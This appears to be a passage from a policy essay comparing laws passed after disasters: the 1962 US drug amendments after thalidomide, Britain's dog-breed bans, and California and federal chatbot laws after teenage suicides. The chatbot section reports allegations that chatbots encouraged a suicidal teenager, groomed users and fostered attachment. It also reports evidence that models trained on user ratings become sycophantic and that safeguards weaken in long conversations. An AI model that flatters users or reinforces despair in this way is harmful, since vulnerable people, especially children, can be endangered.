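Under the efficacy rule, the FDA must reject a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" that it does what its maker claims. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Thalidomide would probably have met this standard, so the rule fails the prevention test. A rule requiring longer safety studies would have been a better way to give side effects time to appear. Defenders of the efficacy rule can say that its longer trials also do this, and a year's delay did save many American babies, but any kind of delay would have the same benefit.

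The provisions on trials came much closer to the cause of the American cases. They allowed the government to require animal tests before any testing on people. The government could also require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients personally and not pass the drug on to other doctors or clinics, and require the company to keep records of the results. The regulations that followed required companies to send the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on humans. Under these rules, an official would have seen a proposal to hand an untested sedative to 1,200 doctors before the tablets went out, and would have had a chance to stop the distribution.

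Animal tests might have missed the danger. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. The law also did not specifically mention testing on pregnant animals.

Investigators now had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent. Some of the pregnant women would surely have declined an experimental pill for nausea or sleeplessness. But doctors could skip both requirements if they judged them not feasible or against the patient's interests. A doctor who thought thalidomide harmless might have used this exception to avoid worrying a patient. And no one could have warned the women about birth defects before researchers found the link.

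The law also addressed the near miss in Kelsey's office by ending the automatic approval of applications the FDA had not acted on in time. The agency now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Companies also had to report what happened to patients after a drug went on sale, and the government could suspend approval immediately if it found an imminent hazard. These provisions would have mattered if a less stubborn reviewer had let thalidomide through.

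The rest of the law had less to do with the incident. Advertisements for prescription drugs had to summarize side effects and print the drug's established name at least half as large as its brand name. Other sections covered manufacturing standards, official drug names and the registration of drug makers. The Cato Institute concludes that the main changes concerned efficacy, not safety, and says it knows of no published study showing that drugs have become safer since. Its conclusion is fair to the efficacy rule but understates the importance of the provisions on trials, and a shortage of studies leaves open whether drugs have become safer.

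### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. New chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound nobody has sold before, fell from about 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970, according to figures from the economist Sam Peltzman that Stanford University reproduces. New combinations of existing compounds and other new products fell from 298 a year to 94.

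Peltzman published a well-known study of the law in 1973. His model assumed that companies introduce more drugs when demand grows, measured by things like prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, then used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. His estimate of the law's effect was the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, and it accounted for the whole decline in new drugs.

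To estimate the benefits, Peltzman asked whether doctors had been wasting money on drugs that did not work. If they had, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they found out. He compared demand soon after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that there had been little waste. Seidman gives the resulting yearly figures:

| Effect of the 1962 law | Value to consumers per year |
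|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information | −$300 to −$400 million |
| Less competition and higher prices | −$50 million |
| Total | −$250 to −$350 million |

Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He thought the law had so far brought no significant safety benefit and had not delayed any extraordinary medical advance. But he suggested that the country would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new drugs.

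Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman blamed the law for all of the decline in new drugs that his model could not explain. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries. Safety testing was becoming more sophisticated and expensive anyway. Thalidomide itself had frightened drug makers and doctors, and the economist Stanley Lebergott argued that there would have been fewer new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

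To separate these explanations, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same scientific difficulties and the same scandal but did not have to formally prove efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so the extra American decline was about twofold. Using statistical models that counted the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, they similarly estimated that the American rules had raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This effect is large, but it explains only somewhat more than a third of the total rise in costs.

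The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline, and he answered that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. Grabowski and colleagues reported that most academic lists showed a fall in important drugs.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, examined individual drugs and found that many useful ones reached Britain first between 1962 and 1971. He concluded that the United States had lost more from its caution than it had gained. In 1973, FDA officials told a Senate subcommittee that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. A year later, the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew that statement and called some lag "an inevitable result" of the legal standards. But not all of the lag came from the law. The FDA approved no new heart drugs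 between 1968 and 1972, and some staff members blamed one official who thought there were already enough drugs on the market.

The amendments hurt some patients more than others. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs to the years after the amendments, when trials became much more expensive. Companies neglect these drugs because too few people need them. Slow approval can also do harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

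### The drugs already on the market

The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 for safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (National Academies, 2013) describes how 180 specialists in 30 panels examined companies' submissions, FDA files and medical journals, and judged each claim separately.

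The panels considered about 16,500 claims for 4,000 drugs. According to a 1973 summary by the U.S. Supreme Court, 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 drugs were effective for every use their makers claimed. One disputed drug was Lutrexin, which its maker recommended for threatened miscarriage. The FDA had considered the studies too weak to support that claim but had let the drug onto the market because the 1938 law allowed it to judge only safety. When the panel asked for evidence, the company sent a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter.

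A claim without good evidence may still be true, and a drug can be ineffective for one use and effective for another. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective for at least one use, but 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective. Mintz (1969) reported that the review's panels on antibiotic combinations judged about 40 products ineffective and at least 50 combinations dangerous. Acting on the review's findings has taken decades. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists final decisions from as late as 2022 and a few cases that remain open.

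These results are hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding of little waste. Expert ratings he had also checked suggested that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, but most new products were combinations and other variants, which the panels also reviewed. Using demand to detect waste is also a problem. Seidman notes that doctors learn little about a drug from experience unless they run large controlled experiments. If doctors cannot tell that a drug is useless, they will keep prescribing it, and steady demand after four years will look like proof of its value.

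### The case for a mismatched rule

The argument that Congress was right to pass the efficacy rule in 1962 needs four premises:

1. Companies were selling many drugs on claims they could not support, and this harmed patients.
2. Requiring proof of efficacy does more good than harm.
3. Congress would not have passed the requirement then without the thalidomide scandal.
4. Passing it did not displace rules aimed at the causes of the thalidomide cases.

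Thalidomide was not a reason to require proof of efficacy, but if all four are true, Congress still used the opportunity well, because the requirement reduced a different risk.

The efficacy review strongly supports the claim that unproven drugs were common. Kefauver's bill was gutted just before the scandal, which is good evidence that it needed the scandal to pass, though a later Congress might have revived it. The efficacy requirement displaced few other reforms, because the same law also tightened the rules on trials, consent and approval. In the airport case, by contrast, Congress spent weeks arguing about who should employ the screeners.

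The case that the efficacy rule does more good than harm is plausible but not proven. Peltzman probably understated its benefits, but the comparison with Britain confirms that it also did substantial harm. An economist on a government review panel in the 1970s thought the evidence could not support a firm judgement about the law's overall effect on consumers. The rules on trials and consent are easier to defend, because they addressed a fault that the incident had exposed and would have been worth having even if every drug on the market had worked.

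### Objections

The law's good results do not make the public justification for it honest. People who supported the law because of thalidomide could easily believe that proof of efficacy would prevent another such disaster. This confusion was still evident at the Senate hearings in 1973. Peltzman's criticism there was mainly about the cost of proving efficacy, but an FDA witness answered that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. That reply would have been relevant to a proposal to abolish safety testing, but as a defence of the efficacy rule it made a reasonable question about costs sound callous.

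The speed of the final vote also left little time to study what harm the law might do. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That is unfair to the efficacy rule, which Kefauver had been promoting since well before the crisis, but the years of hearings were about the industry's faults, not the harm of delaying new drugs. Congress showed little interest in that question afterwards, either. An FDA commissioner of the 1970s said that the agency could not find a single hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman's explanation is that victims of a bad drug can testify, while people who would have benefited from an unapproved drug usually don't know it.

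Luck also played a part. Kefauver happened to have a bill about drug efficacy, and his aide happened to know about Kelsey. A senator with a worse bill and an equally alert aide could have used the same story to pass it. Congress did reject some pending proposals, including Kefauver's price provisions, but the industry had fought those hard, so their defeat is little evidence of their merits either way. The 1962 law shows that a mismatched rule can be worth having, but it gives no reason to expect that the next one will be.

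## Britain's bans on dog breeds

In 1991 Britain banned pit bull terriers and three other types of dog after pit bulls badly injured several people. How dangerous a dog is depends partly on how its owner raises, trains and supervises it, and critics say the ban did not address those causes. In 2023 the government decided to ban a fifth type, the XL Bully.

### Ten weeks in 1991

On 8 May 1991, two pit bulls attacked Frank Tempest and severely injured his face. Another pit bull attacked its owners' two-year-old grandchild. On 18 May, a pit bull seriously injured Rucksana Khan, a six-year-old girl in Bradford. Four days later, the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, announced a ban in the House of Commons, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. Imports had become illegal the night before.

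Baker presented the bill on 4 June. The Commons took it through all its stages in a single sitting that began on 10 June. It became law on 25 July, 68 days after the Bradford attack. The same government had rejected a breed ban two years earlier. Lawson (2019), in *Dogs and the Criminology of Control*, quotes a Home Office minister who in 1989 called such a ban "manifest nonsense" and said that recent attacks had involved many breeds.

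The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* named two types, the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and let the Home Secretary add others that appeared to be bred for fighting. The government used this power to add the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. The Act made it a crime to breed, sell or give away these dogs and, from 30 November 1991, to own one without an exemption. To get an exemption, an owner had to register the dog, have it neutered and marked, and insure it. The dog had to wear a muzzle and a lead in public.

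The Act also made it an offence to let a dog of any breed be dangerously out of control in a public place. This provision regulated owners' conduct and was based on a consultation paper the government had published in June 1990, almost a year before the attacks.

### Who bites, and where

In the debate on Baker's statement, an MP said pit bulls had made 111 (24%) of the 465 serious dog attacks in London over the previous year. Another MP, in a late-night debate recorded in Hansard (1991), said about 90 other breeds were involved and understood that police forces did not normally record the breed.

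The 24% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of London's dogs were pit bulls, and the government had no figures on that. If the share was 2%, a pit bull was about 15 times as likely as any other dog to make a serious attack, but if it was 24%, a pit bull was no more likely to do so. Even a 15-fold difference would not show that the breed was the cause. Baker said that many owners trained pit bulls to be aggressive, so the difference would reflect both the breed and the people who chose it.

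The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), an official body that advises on animal welfare, lists breed as one of several possible causes of a serious bite. The others include the dog's genes, early development, training and what triggered the bite. In 1991, one MP told Baker about a family pet, not of a banned type, that had severely attacked a young girl at feeding time. Keeping the girl away from the dog while it ate would have been a simple precaution regardless of breed.

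The best figures on dog-bite victims come from English hospital records for 1998 to 2018, which Tulloch, Owczarczak-Garstecka and colleagues (2021) examined in *English hospital episode data analysis (1998–2018)*. Children aged five to nine had the highest admission rate, and rates were higher in poorer neighbourhoods. Where the records gave a specific location, 91% of the children and 80% of the adults had been bitten at home. About 60% of the records gave no location, so the true shares could be different.

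The 1991 Act did little about bites at home. Exempted dogs needed a muzzle only in public, and the offence of losing control of a dog did not apply in the owner's house. *Dangerous dogs* (Bleasdale-Hill and Dickinson, 2016) reports police chiefs' complaint that owners were "effectively immune from criminal prosecution" after some very serious attacks on private property. Parliament extended the offence to private property in 2014, with an exception for attacks on trespassers in a home.

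### What the hospital figures can show

Researchers at one urban accident and emergency department recorded 134 consecutive bites by mammals, including people, before the Act came into force, and another 134 two years later. Dogs inflicted 99 of the bites in the first group (73.9%) and 98 in the second (73.1%). People with bites of any kind made up 1.2% of the department's patients before the Act and 1.23% after it. The banned breeds accounted for only a small proportion of the injuries, and human bites were as common as bites from the breed of dog that bit most often.

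The researchers concluded that the Act did little to protect the public. Their study shows that the Act brought no dramatic fall in bites. But its samples were so small that chance could easily have hidden a real fall of a tenth or even a fifth. A ban on a type that causes few bites also could not have reduced the total by much. The study counted mostly ordinary bites, while Baker had justified the ban by the severity of the worst attacks.

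Tulloch and colleagues found that hospital admissions for dog injuries rose from 6.34 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 14.99 in 2018. The rate for adults tripled, while the rate for children stayed at around 14. This rise does not prove that the ban failed, because the records start seven years after the Act and there is no earlier rate to compare. The hospital codes also cover people whom a dog struck but did not bite, and they do not identify the breed.

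More seriously, neither set of figures can be compared with figures from similar places that had no ban over the same years, so nobody can tell how fast admissions would have risen if pit bulls had stayed legal. Admissions may have risen because more people bought dogs or because hospitals became better at recording bites. Nilson, Damsager and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites*, consider the usual methods for studying such bans flawed. They looked instead for a break in the pattern of bites at a hospital in Odense, Denmark, after the Danish ban, and found that the ban had a "highly limited effect". This is better evidence than the British counts, though it comes from one hospital in another country.

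Deaths are an even weaker guide because there are so few. Tulloch and colleagues found about four a year in the English records, probably an underestimate because it leaves out people who died outside hospital. If the true average is four, the yearly count will be between one and eight in about 24 years out of 25 by chance alone. Eight deaths in one year could prompt a new law, and a fall to two in a later year could make the law seem to have worked, even though the underlying risk had not changed.

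### A reflex and a stock of ready-made solutions

The best-known study of why Britain passed the Act is by the political scientists Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood. *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?* (Lodge and Hood, 2002) compares several European countries. They argue that, if the political conditions are right, a single dog bite can confront politicians with a "forced choice", in which doing nothing is no longer an option.

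Political conditions in Britain in May 1991 favoured new regulation. John Major had recently become prime minister, the country was in recession and an election was approaching. Baker was in a weak position after a major prison riot. Labour was also pressing the government on dangerous dogs. On 14 May, four days before the Bradford attack, the Labour MP Terry Lewis had proposed a motion, *Control Of Dangerous Breeds Of Dogs* (Lewis, 1991), calling for the destruction of pit bulls and tosas.

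A forced choice explains why a government acts, but not which measures it chooses. According to Lawson, Lodge and Hood describe governments as "filters" rather than "weathervanes" because they respond to pressure in ways that suit their own programme. Opinion polls in 1991 showed clear support for both a ban and a national register of dogs, but the government adopted the ban and refused the register. A later chapter, *Pavlovian Innovation, Pet Solutions and Economizing on Rationality?* (Hood and Lodge, 2005), uses the term "pet solutions" for remedies that politicians already favour. The out-of-control offence was one, since the Home Office had consulted on it in 1990. Lodge and Hood say the attacks of 1991 sped up changes to the criminal law that departments had already been considering.

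Labour's preferred solution was a dog register. Baker objected that everyone knew who owned the dogs in the recent attacks, and that a number on the collar would not have prevented them. He was right about those attacks, but that did not settle whether a register would reduce future ones. *Dog attacks*, a commentary in a BMJ journal, argues that a register would at least have shown which dogs were aggressive and needed closer supervision.

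The choice of breeds was political too. In 1989 a Scottish newspaper published a list of five "potential killers" that it attributed to experts at the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), a charity. The list, which an MP read out in Parliament (Hansard, 1989), included Rottweilers, Dobermanns and German shepherds as well as pit bulls. Baker left these breeds, apart from pit bulls, out of the ban because they had not been bred to fight. Their owners also had more influence than pit bull owners. In his memoirs, which Lawson quotes, Baker conceded that Alsatians (German shepherds) and other domestic breeds caused the largest number of reported attacks. He added that restricting such dogs would have "infuriated the 'green welly' brigade", meaning well-off country people.

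Lawson doubts that a forced choice is a complete explanation, because similar attacks under earlier governments had not led to anything so drastic. In 1975, after guard dogs had killed two people, Parliament regulated how owners kept guard dogs but banned no breed. Lawson was a lobbyist for the RSPCA, which now opposes breed bans, but the parliamentary record supports the account of the government's change of mind.

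The Act became a standard example of bad law. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) recounts that a court called it "notoriously ill-conceived" in 2008. But Spark (2023) notes in *Striking the balance* that Hood did not consider the Act a universal failure as a piece of regulation.

### The XL Bully

In 2023 the number of people killed by dogs rose sharply. In September, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the government would ban the XL Bully, the largest kind of American bully. Weir's *Dangerous Dogs* compares this response to the one in 1991. The first restrictions began on 31 December 2023, and from 1 February 2024 it was a crime in England and Wales to own an XL Bully without an exemption.

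Officials had estimated that there were about 10,000 XL Bullies. Defra, the department in charge of the policy, reports in its *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026) that more than 57,000 owners registered one. Another 406 owners had their dogs put down and claimed compensation. In January 2025, police chiefs expected to spend more than £25 million on kennels and vets' bills by the end of the financial year, a rise of 500%. The government contributed £9.5 million.

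The total number of attacks has hardly changed so far. Police in England and Wales recorded 30,539 offences in 2023 in which a dog injured a person or an assistance dog, according to *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, a paper on assessing bite risk. *Everyday philosophy*, a newspaper column by Warburton, gives a figure of over 30,000 attacks for 2024. The BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* reports that some attacks since the ban have been fatal.

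These totals are an early and crude test of the ban. They cover every kind of dog, so they could hide a large fall in attacks by XL Bullies. Owners are also allowed to keep their registered dogs for life, so the type will take years to disappear. The 2024 figures mainly test the effect of muzzles and leads in public, which do not prevent attacks in the home.

The government has since come closer to addressing that cause. Defra's *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026) announced a rule, in force since 1 November 2026, that bars owners of exempted dogs from leaving a child under 12 close to the dog at home without an adult present. The minister responsible added that young children need supervision around all breeds, but the rule covers only the banned ones. The announcement also ended the insurance requirement, because the only available insurer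 had withdrawn. MPs had warned Baker in 1991 that owners were struggling to find cover.

The government could have had better evidence on dog attacks before the XL Bully restrictions began. Research that Defra published two years earlier, in December 2021, recommended a trial of standardised data on attacks. The Animal Sentience Committee found that the taskforce set up to consider the proposals had stagnated and left "an evidence void at the heart of this legislation". The taskforce met again in 2025, but breed bans were outside its remit.

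### The case for banning a type

Supporters of the bans care about how badly a dog can hurt someone as well as how often dogs bite. A terrier and a pit bull may be equally likely to attack, but an adult can pull the terrier off. Baker told the Commons that adults could not stop a pit bull once it had started an attack. On this view, the dog's strength makes the injury worse even when the owner's carelessness leads to the attack, so counting all bites is the wrong way to judge the law.

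This argument is sound, and it means the ban was not a complete mismatch. The ban would probably have prevented the attacks of May 1991 if the owners had obeyed it by giving up their dogs. But the argument depends on the banned types doing more damage than other dogs of similar size, and Baker's evidence for that was thin. He relied on the animal psychologist Roger Mugford, who had written that all pit bulls "go bad". Mugford later campaigned against the Act and testified for owners in court. Defra says that XL Bullies played a disproportionate part in the recent rise in attacks, but it accepts that the evidence for banning them was limited.

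Supporters also argue that the ban helps enforcement. Police can see what a dog looks like before it hurts anyone, whereas bad training and poor supervision often come to light only after a bite. The RSPCA (2024) acknowledges that some people regard the ban as an "essential enforcement tool" for this reason, but says the evidence suggests that such bans do not reduce bites.

In practice, types have been harder to police than this suggests. The Act makes owners prove that a dog is not of a banned type, which helps prosecutors but is hard on owners of mongrels with broad heads. Dogs can spend long periods in kennels while experts assess them. *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (Harding, 2022) reports that Lodge and Hood found police enforcement in the 1990s "patchy".

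### Near-substitutes

Anyone who wants a powerful, frightening dog can replace a banned breed with a similar one. MPs knew this before the Act. In a May 1990 motion, *Control Of Fighting Dogs*, Williams (1990) complained that pit bulls had arrived just as the public was learning to fear Rottweilers, and that breeders were already crossing pit bulls with other large dogs.

Substitution can cancel most of a ban's benefit. Let s be the banned type's share of serious attacks, c the proportion of those dogs that the ban removes, and k the danger of a typical replacement relative to the dog it replaces. If every owner gets another dog, the share of attacks that the ban prevents is

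r = c × s × (1 − k)

This example uses the London figure of 24% for s and assumes that the ban removes 80% of the targeted dogs. Serious attacks fall by about 17% if the replacements are a tenth as dangerous, by about 10% if they are half as dangerous, and not at all if they are equally dangerous.

The drafters of the Act tried to prevent this by banning "types" instead of breeds, so that crosses with the right physical features would count, and by letting ministers add new types. Baker admitted in Hansard (1991) that defining a cross-breed was a problem and that people might confuse pit bulls with Staffordshire terriers. The XL Bully is not a specific breed either, and ministers had to act again after it became common. This is consistent with owners substituting one type for another, but proving it would require knowing how many XL Bully owners would otherwise have bought a pit bull.

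A broader definition covers more substitutes but also more harmless dogs. Some owners no longer believe that the dogs they registered as XL Bullies are of that type, and Parallel Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs* (2026) records that the government is working on a way to withdraw their certificates. Any ban on a class of things, including a class of AI model, involves a choice between a narrow definition that people can get around and a broad one that also restricts harmless things. This is less of a problem when the rule depends on the dangerous property itself. Countryfile's *Two years on* describes a proposal to make owners of dogs above a certain weight show that they can handle them. Breeders could not avoid a weight limit by crossing one heavy dog with another, but the limit would also apply to many placid Labradors.

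## Chatbot laws after teenage suicides

Several American teenagers have died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with AI chatbots, and some of their parents have sued the chatbot companies. California passed a law on these chatbots in 2025 and a much stricter one in 2026, and a bill in Congress would set a national age limit. The 2025 law relied mostly on reminders and referrals, which are easy to check but would probably not have prevented the best-known deaths. The 2026 law addresses the likely causes more directly, though mainly for children.

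### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking with invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. K-12 Dive quotes her testimony that Character.AI's chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, and that the company had designed them to keep children engaged. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl named Juliana who started using chatbots at 13 and died within a year.

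Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after many conversations about suicide with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

Some accounts treat these allegations as established. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that Raine died after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and a press release from the office of Senator Padilla, who sponsored both California laws, refers to "coaching by ChatGPT". OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, saying that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.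 But on the day the parents sued, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

The best-known court ruling did not determine what caused the death at issue. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no trial tested the evidence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

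### What may have contributed

The best-documented problem is that safeguards weaken in long conversations, which OpenAI has admitted and outside testers have also found. In November 2025, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and a Stanford University laboratory reported that four leading chatbots usually responded well to an explicit mention of suicide in a short exchange. The chatbots did much worse in longer conversations like those teenagers have, where warning signs were scattered over many messages.

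Tests that use single questions cannot detect this. In a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide 100 times each and compared the 9,000 answers with risk ratings by 13 clinicians. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude did not directly answer the most dangerous questions, but the chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, by its own measurements, an updated version of GPT-5, since replaced, behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77%, and that its reliability stayed above 95% in long conversations.

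Longer conversations would be riskier even if safeguards did not weaken. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n replies is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 replies and 63% for 100. The risk grows faster if the model becomes less reliable as the conversation goes on.

A second possible cause is that companies train models to please users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, explains that developers adjust models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This makes models sycophantic, meaning biased towards reinforcing what the user already believes. The analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did.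 Users also trusted the sycophantic models more and wanted to keep using them, which gives companies a reason not to fix the problem. The study concerned everyday behaviour and conflicts, so it shows how a chatbot could reinforce despair but not that one did so in these cases.

Garcia's main complaint was about products designed to make users attached to them. The evidence on the effects of such products is mixed. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who chose to use it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so they could not tell whether heavier use had these effects or lonelier people used it more.

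The lack of a handover to a human is easier to establish. If the Raines' account of the 377 flagged messages is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger but the company had no effective way to act on it. Handovers would require a large staff. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If trained reviewers spent ten minutes on each person, the company would need about 5,000 of them working full-time.

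Finally, these teenagers may have had troubles unrelated to AI, as OpenAI says of Raine. A prior illness and a chatbot's bad reply can still both be contributing causes, like the drink and the sharp curve in Halpern's example of a road accident, and a company can change only its own part. But such troubles would mean that even a perfect chatbot law could not prevent every such death.

### Three sets of rules

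State senators introduced California's first law, SB 243, in January 2025, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. That was after Garcia had sued but three months before Raine died, so the bill was not a response to his death. The text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

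Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. Hours later he vetoed a stricter bill, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). That bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", named after Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text.

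The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. A Senate committee voted unanimously on 30 April 2026 to send the bill to the full Senate (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The details below come from Hawley's substitute text (U.S. Senate, *GUARD Act*, 2026).

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law (SB 1119) | GUARD Act |
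|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed; main duties begin in July 2027 | Bill before the Senate |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | To known minors and to anyone who might be misled | Repeated notices to children | To everyone at the start of each conversation |
| Time | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour per session and two hours a day for children, unless a parent changes the limit | No limit |
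| Suicide risk | Protocol and crisis referral for all users | For children, also a notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line | Fines for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that induces minors to harm themselves |
| Age | No age check | Company determines age or treats every user as a child | Age verification; no AI companions for under-18s |
| Outside checks | Yearly report to the state from July 2027 | First independent audit by January 2029 | No audits or reports |

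Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that New York's legislature also passed a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s in June, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The governor then had to decide whether to sign it. The U.S. House passed its own package on children's online safety the same month. A Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

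### Reminders and referrals

A notice that a chatbot is not human can help only if the user is confused about it, and Setzer apparently was not. The New York Times reported in 2024 that he knew he was talking to software and that the app displayed a message above every chat saying that characters' statements were made up. Garcia disputes how clear this was to a child, since some characters claimed to be real people. But a law requiring such a notice mostly requires what the app already did.

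Research suggests that knowing a chatbot is a program does not break a user's emotional bond with it. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 people chat online about either their feelings or plain facts, with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. The partner was always a person. Talking about feelings helped participants as much when they thought the partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. In 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts by users of Replika, a companion app. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs although they knew it was a program.

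Reminders could even do harm. Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, and that repeated reminders may make a lonely user feel more alone. Their argument draws on related studies, not on a trial of reminders with suicidal teenagers. It is a reason to run such a trial before making reminders more frequent, but not a reason to let chatbots pretend to be human. The GUARD Act would forbid chatbots to claim to be a person or a licensed therapist, which addresses a real deception even if reminders do little.

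The break reminder is weak because a user can dismiss it and carry on. SB 243 also requires it only once every three hours, so many dangerous conversations will end before the first reminder appears.

SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol protects adults as well as children, and it must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. The obligation to prevent harmful content is the valuable part, because if OpenAI's count is correct, Raine received more than 100 referrals and they did not save him. The same conversation can continue after a referral appears on the screen.

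The reporting rule makes this worse by requiring companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have, but not how often a safeguard failed. Under this rule, Raine's conversations could have been counted as 100 referrals, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. A 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that an earlier draft of SB 243 required regular outside audits and would have made companies track suicidal thoughts that the chatbot itself had prompted. Neither requirement is in the final law.

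### Age limits

The argument for an age limit does not depend on knowing why the chatbots failed. A child who cannot use a companion chatbot cannot be harmed by its weak safeguards, its flattery or its pretence of affection. If engineers need years to fix these faults, keeping children away in the meantime is a reasonable precaution, like withdrawing a drug before anyone understands its side effects. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, before Congress had voted on any such limit.

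The GUARD Act's limit would probably have kept Setzer off Character.AI, if the age check worked. Existing accounts would be frozen until their owners proved they were adults, and entering a birth date would not be enough. Companies could accept an identity document, a bank record based on such a document, or any other commercially reasonable method that gives "reasonable certainty".

One possible method is software that estimates age from a photograph. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs on about 11.5 million photos. On visa photos, the typical error of the best programs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in 2014. That is still large for a rule that separates a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9, and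 the results look like this:

| True age | Passes if the cut-off is 18 | Passes if the cut-off is 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15% | 4% |
| 16 | 30% | 10% |
| 19 | 60% | 30% |

With the higher cut-off, the software lets through only a tenth of 16-year-olds, but 70% of 19-year-olds have to prove their age some other way. Identity documents are more accurate, but they require adults to hand over sensitive data, and a teenager may still use a parent's account. Adam's Law relies first on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. This signal is less intrusive, but it is only as accurate as the age somebody entered when setting up the device.

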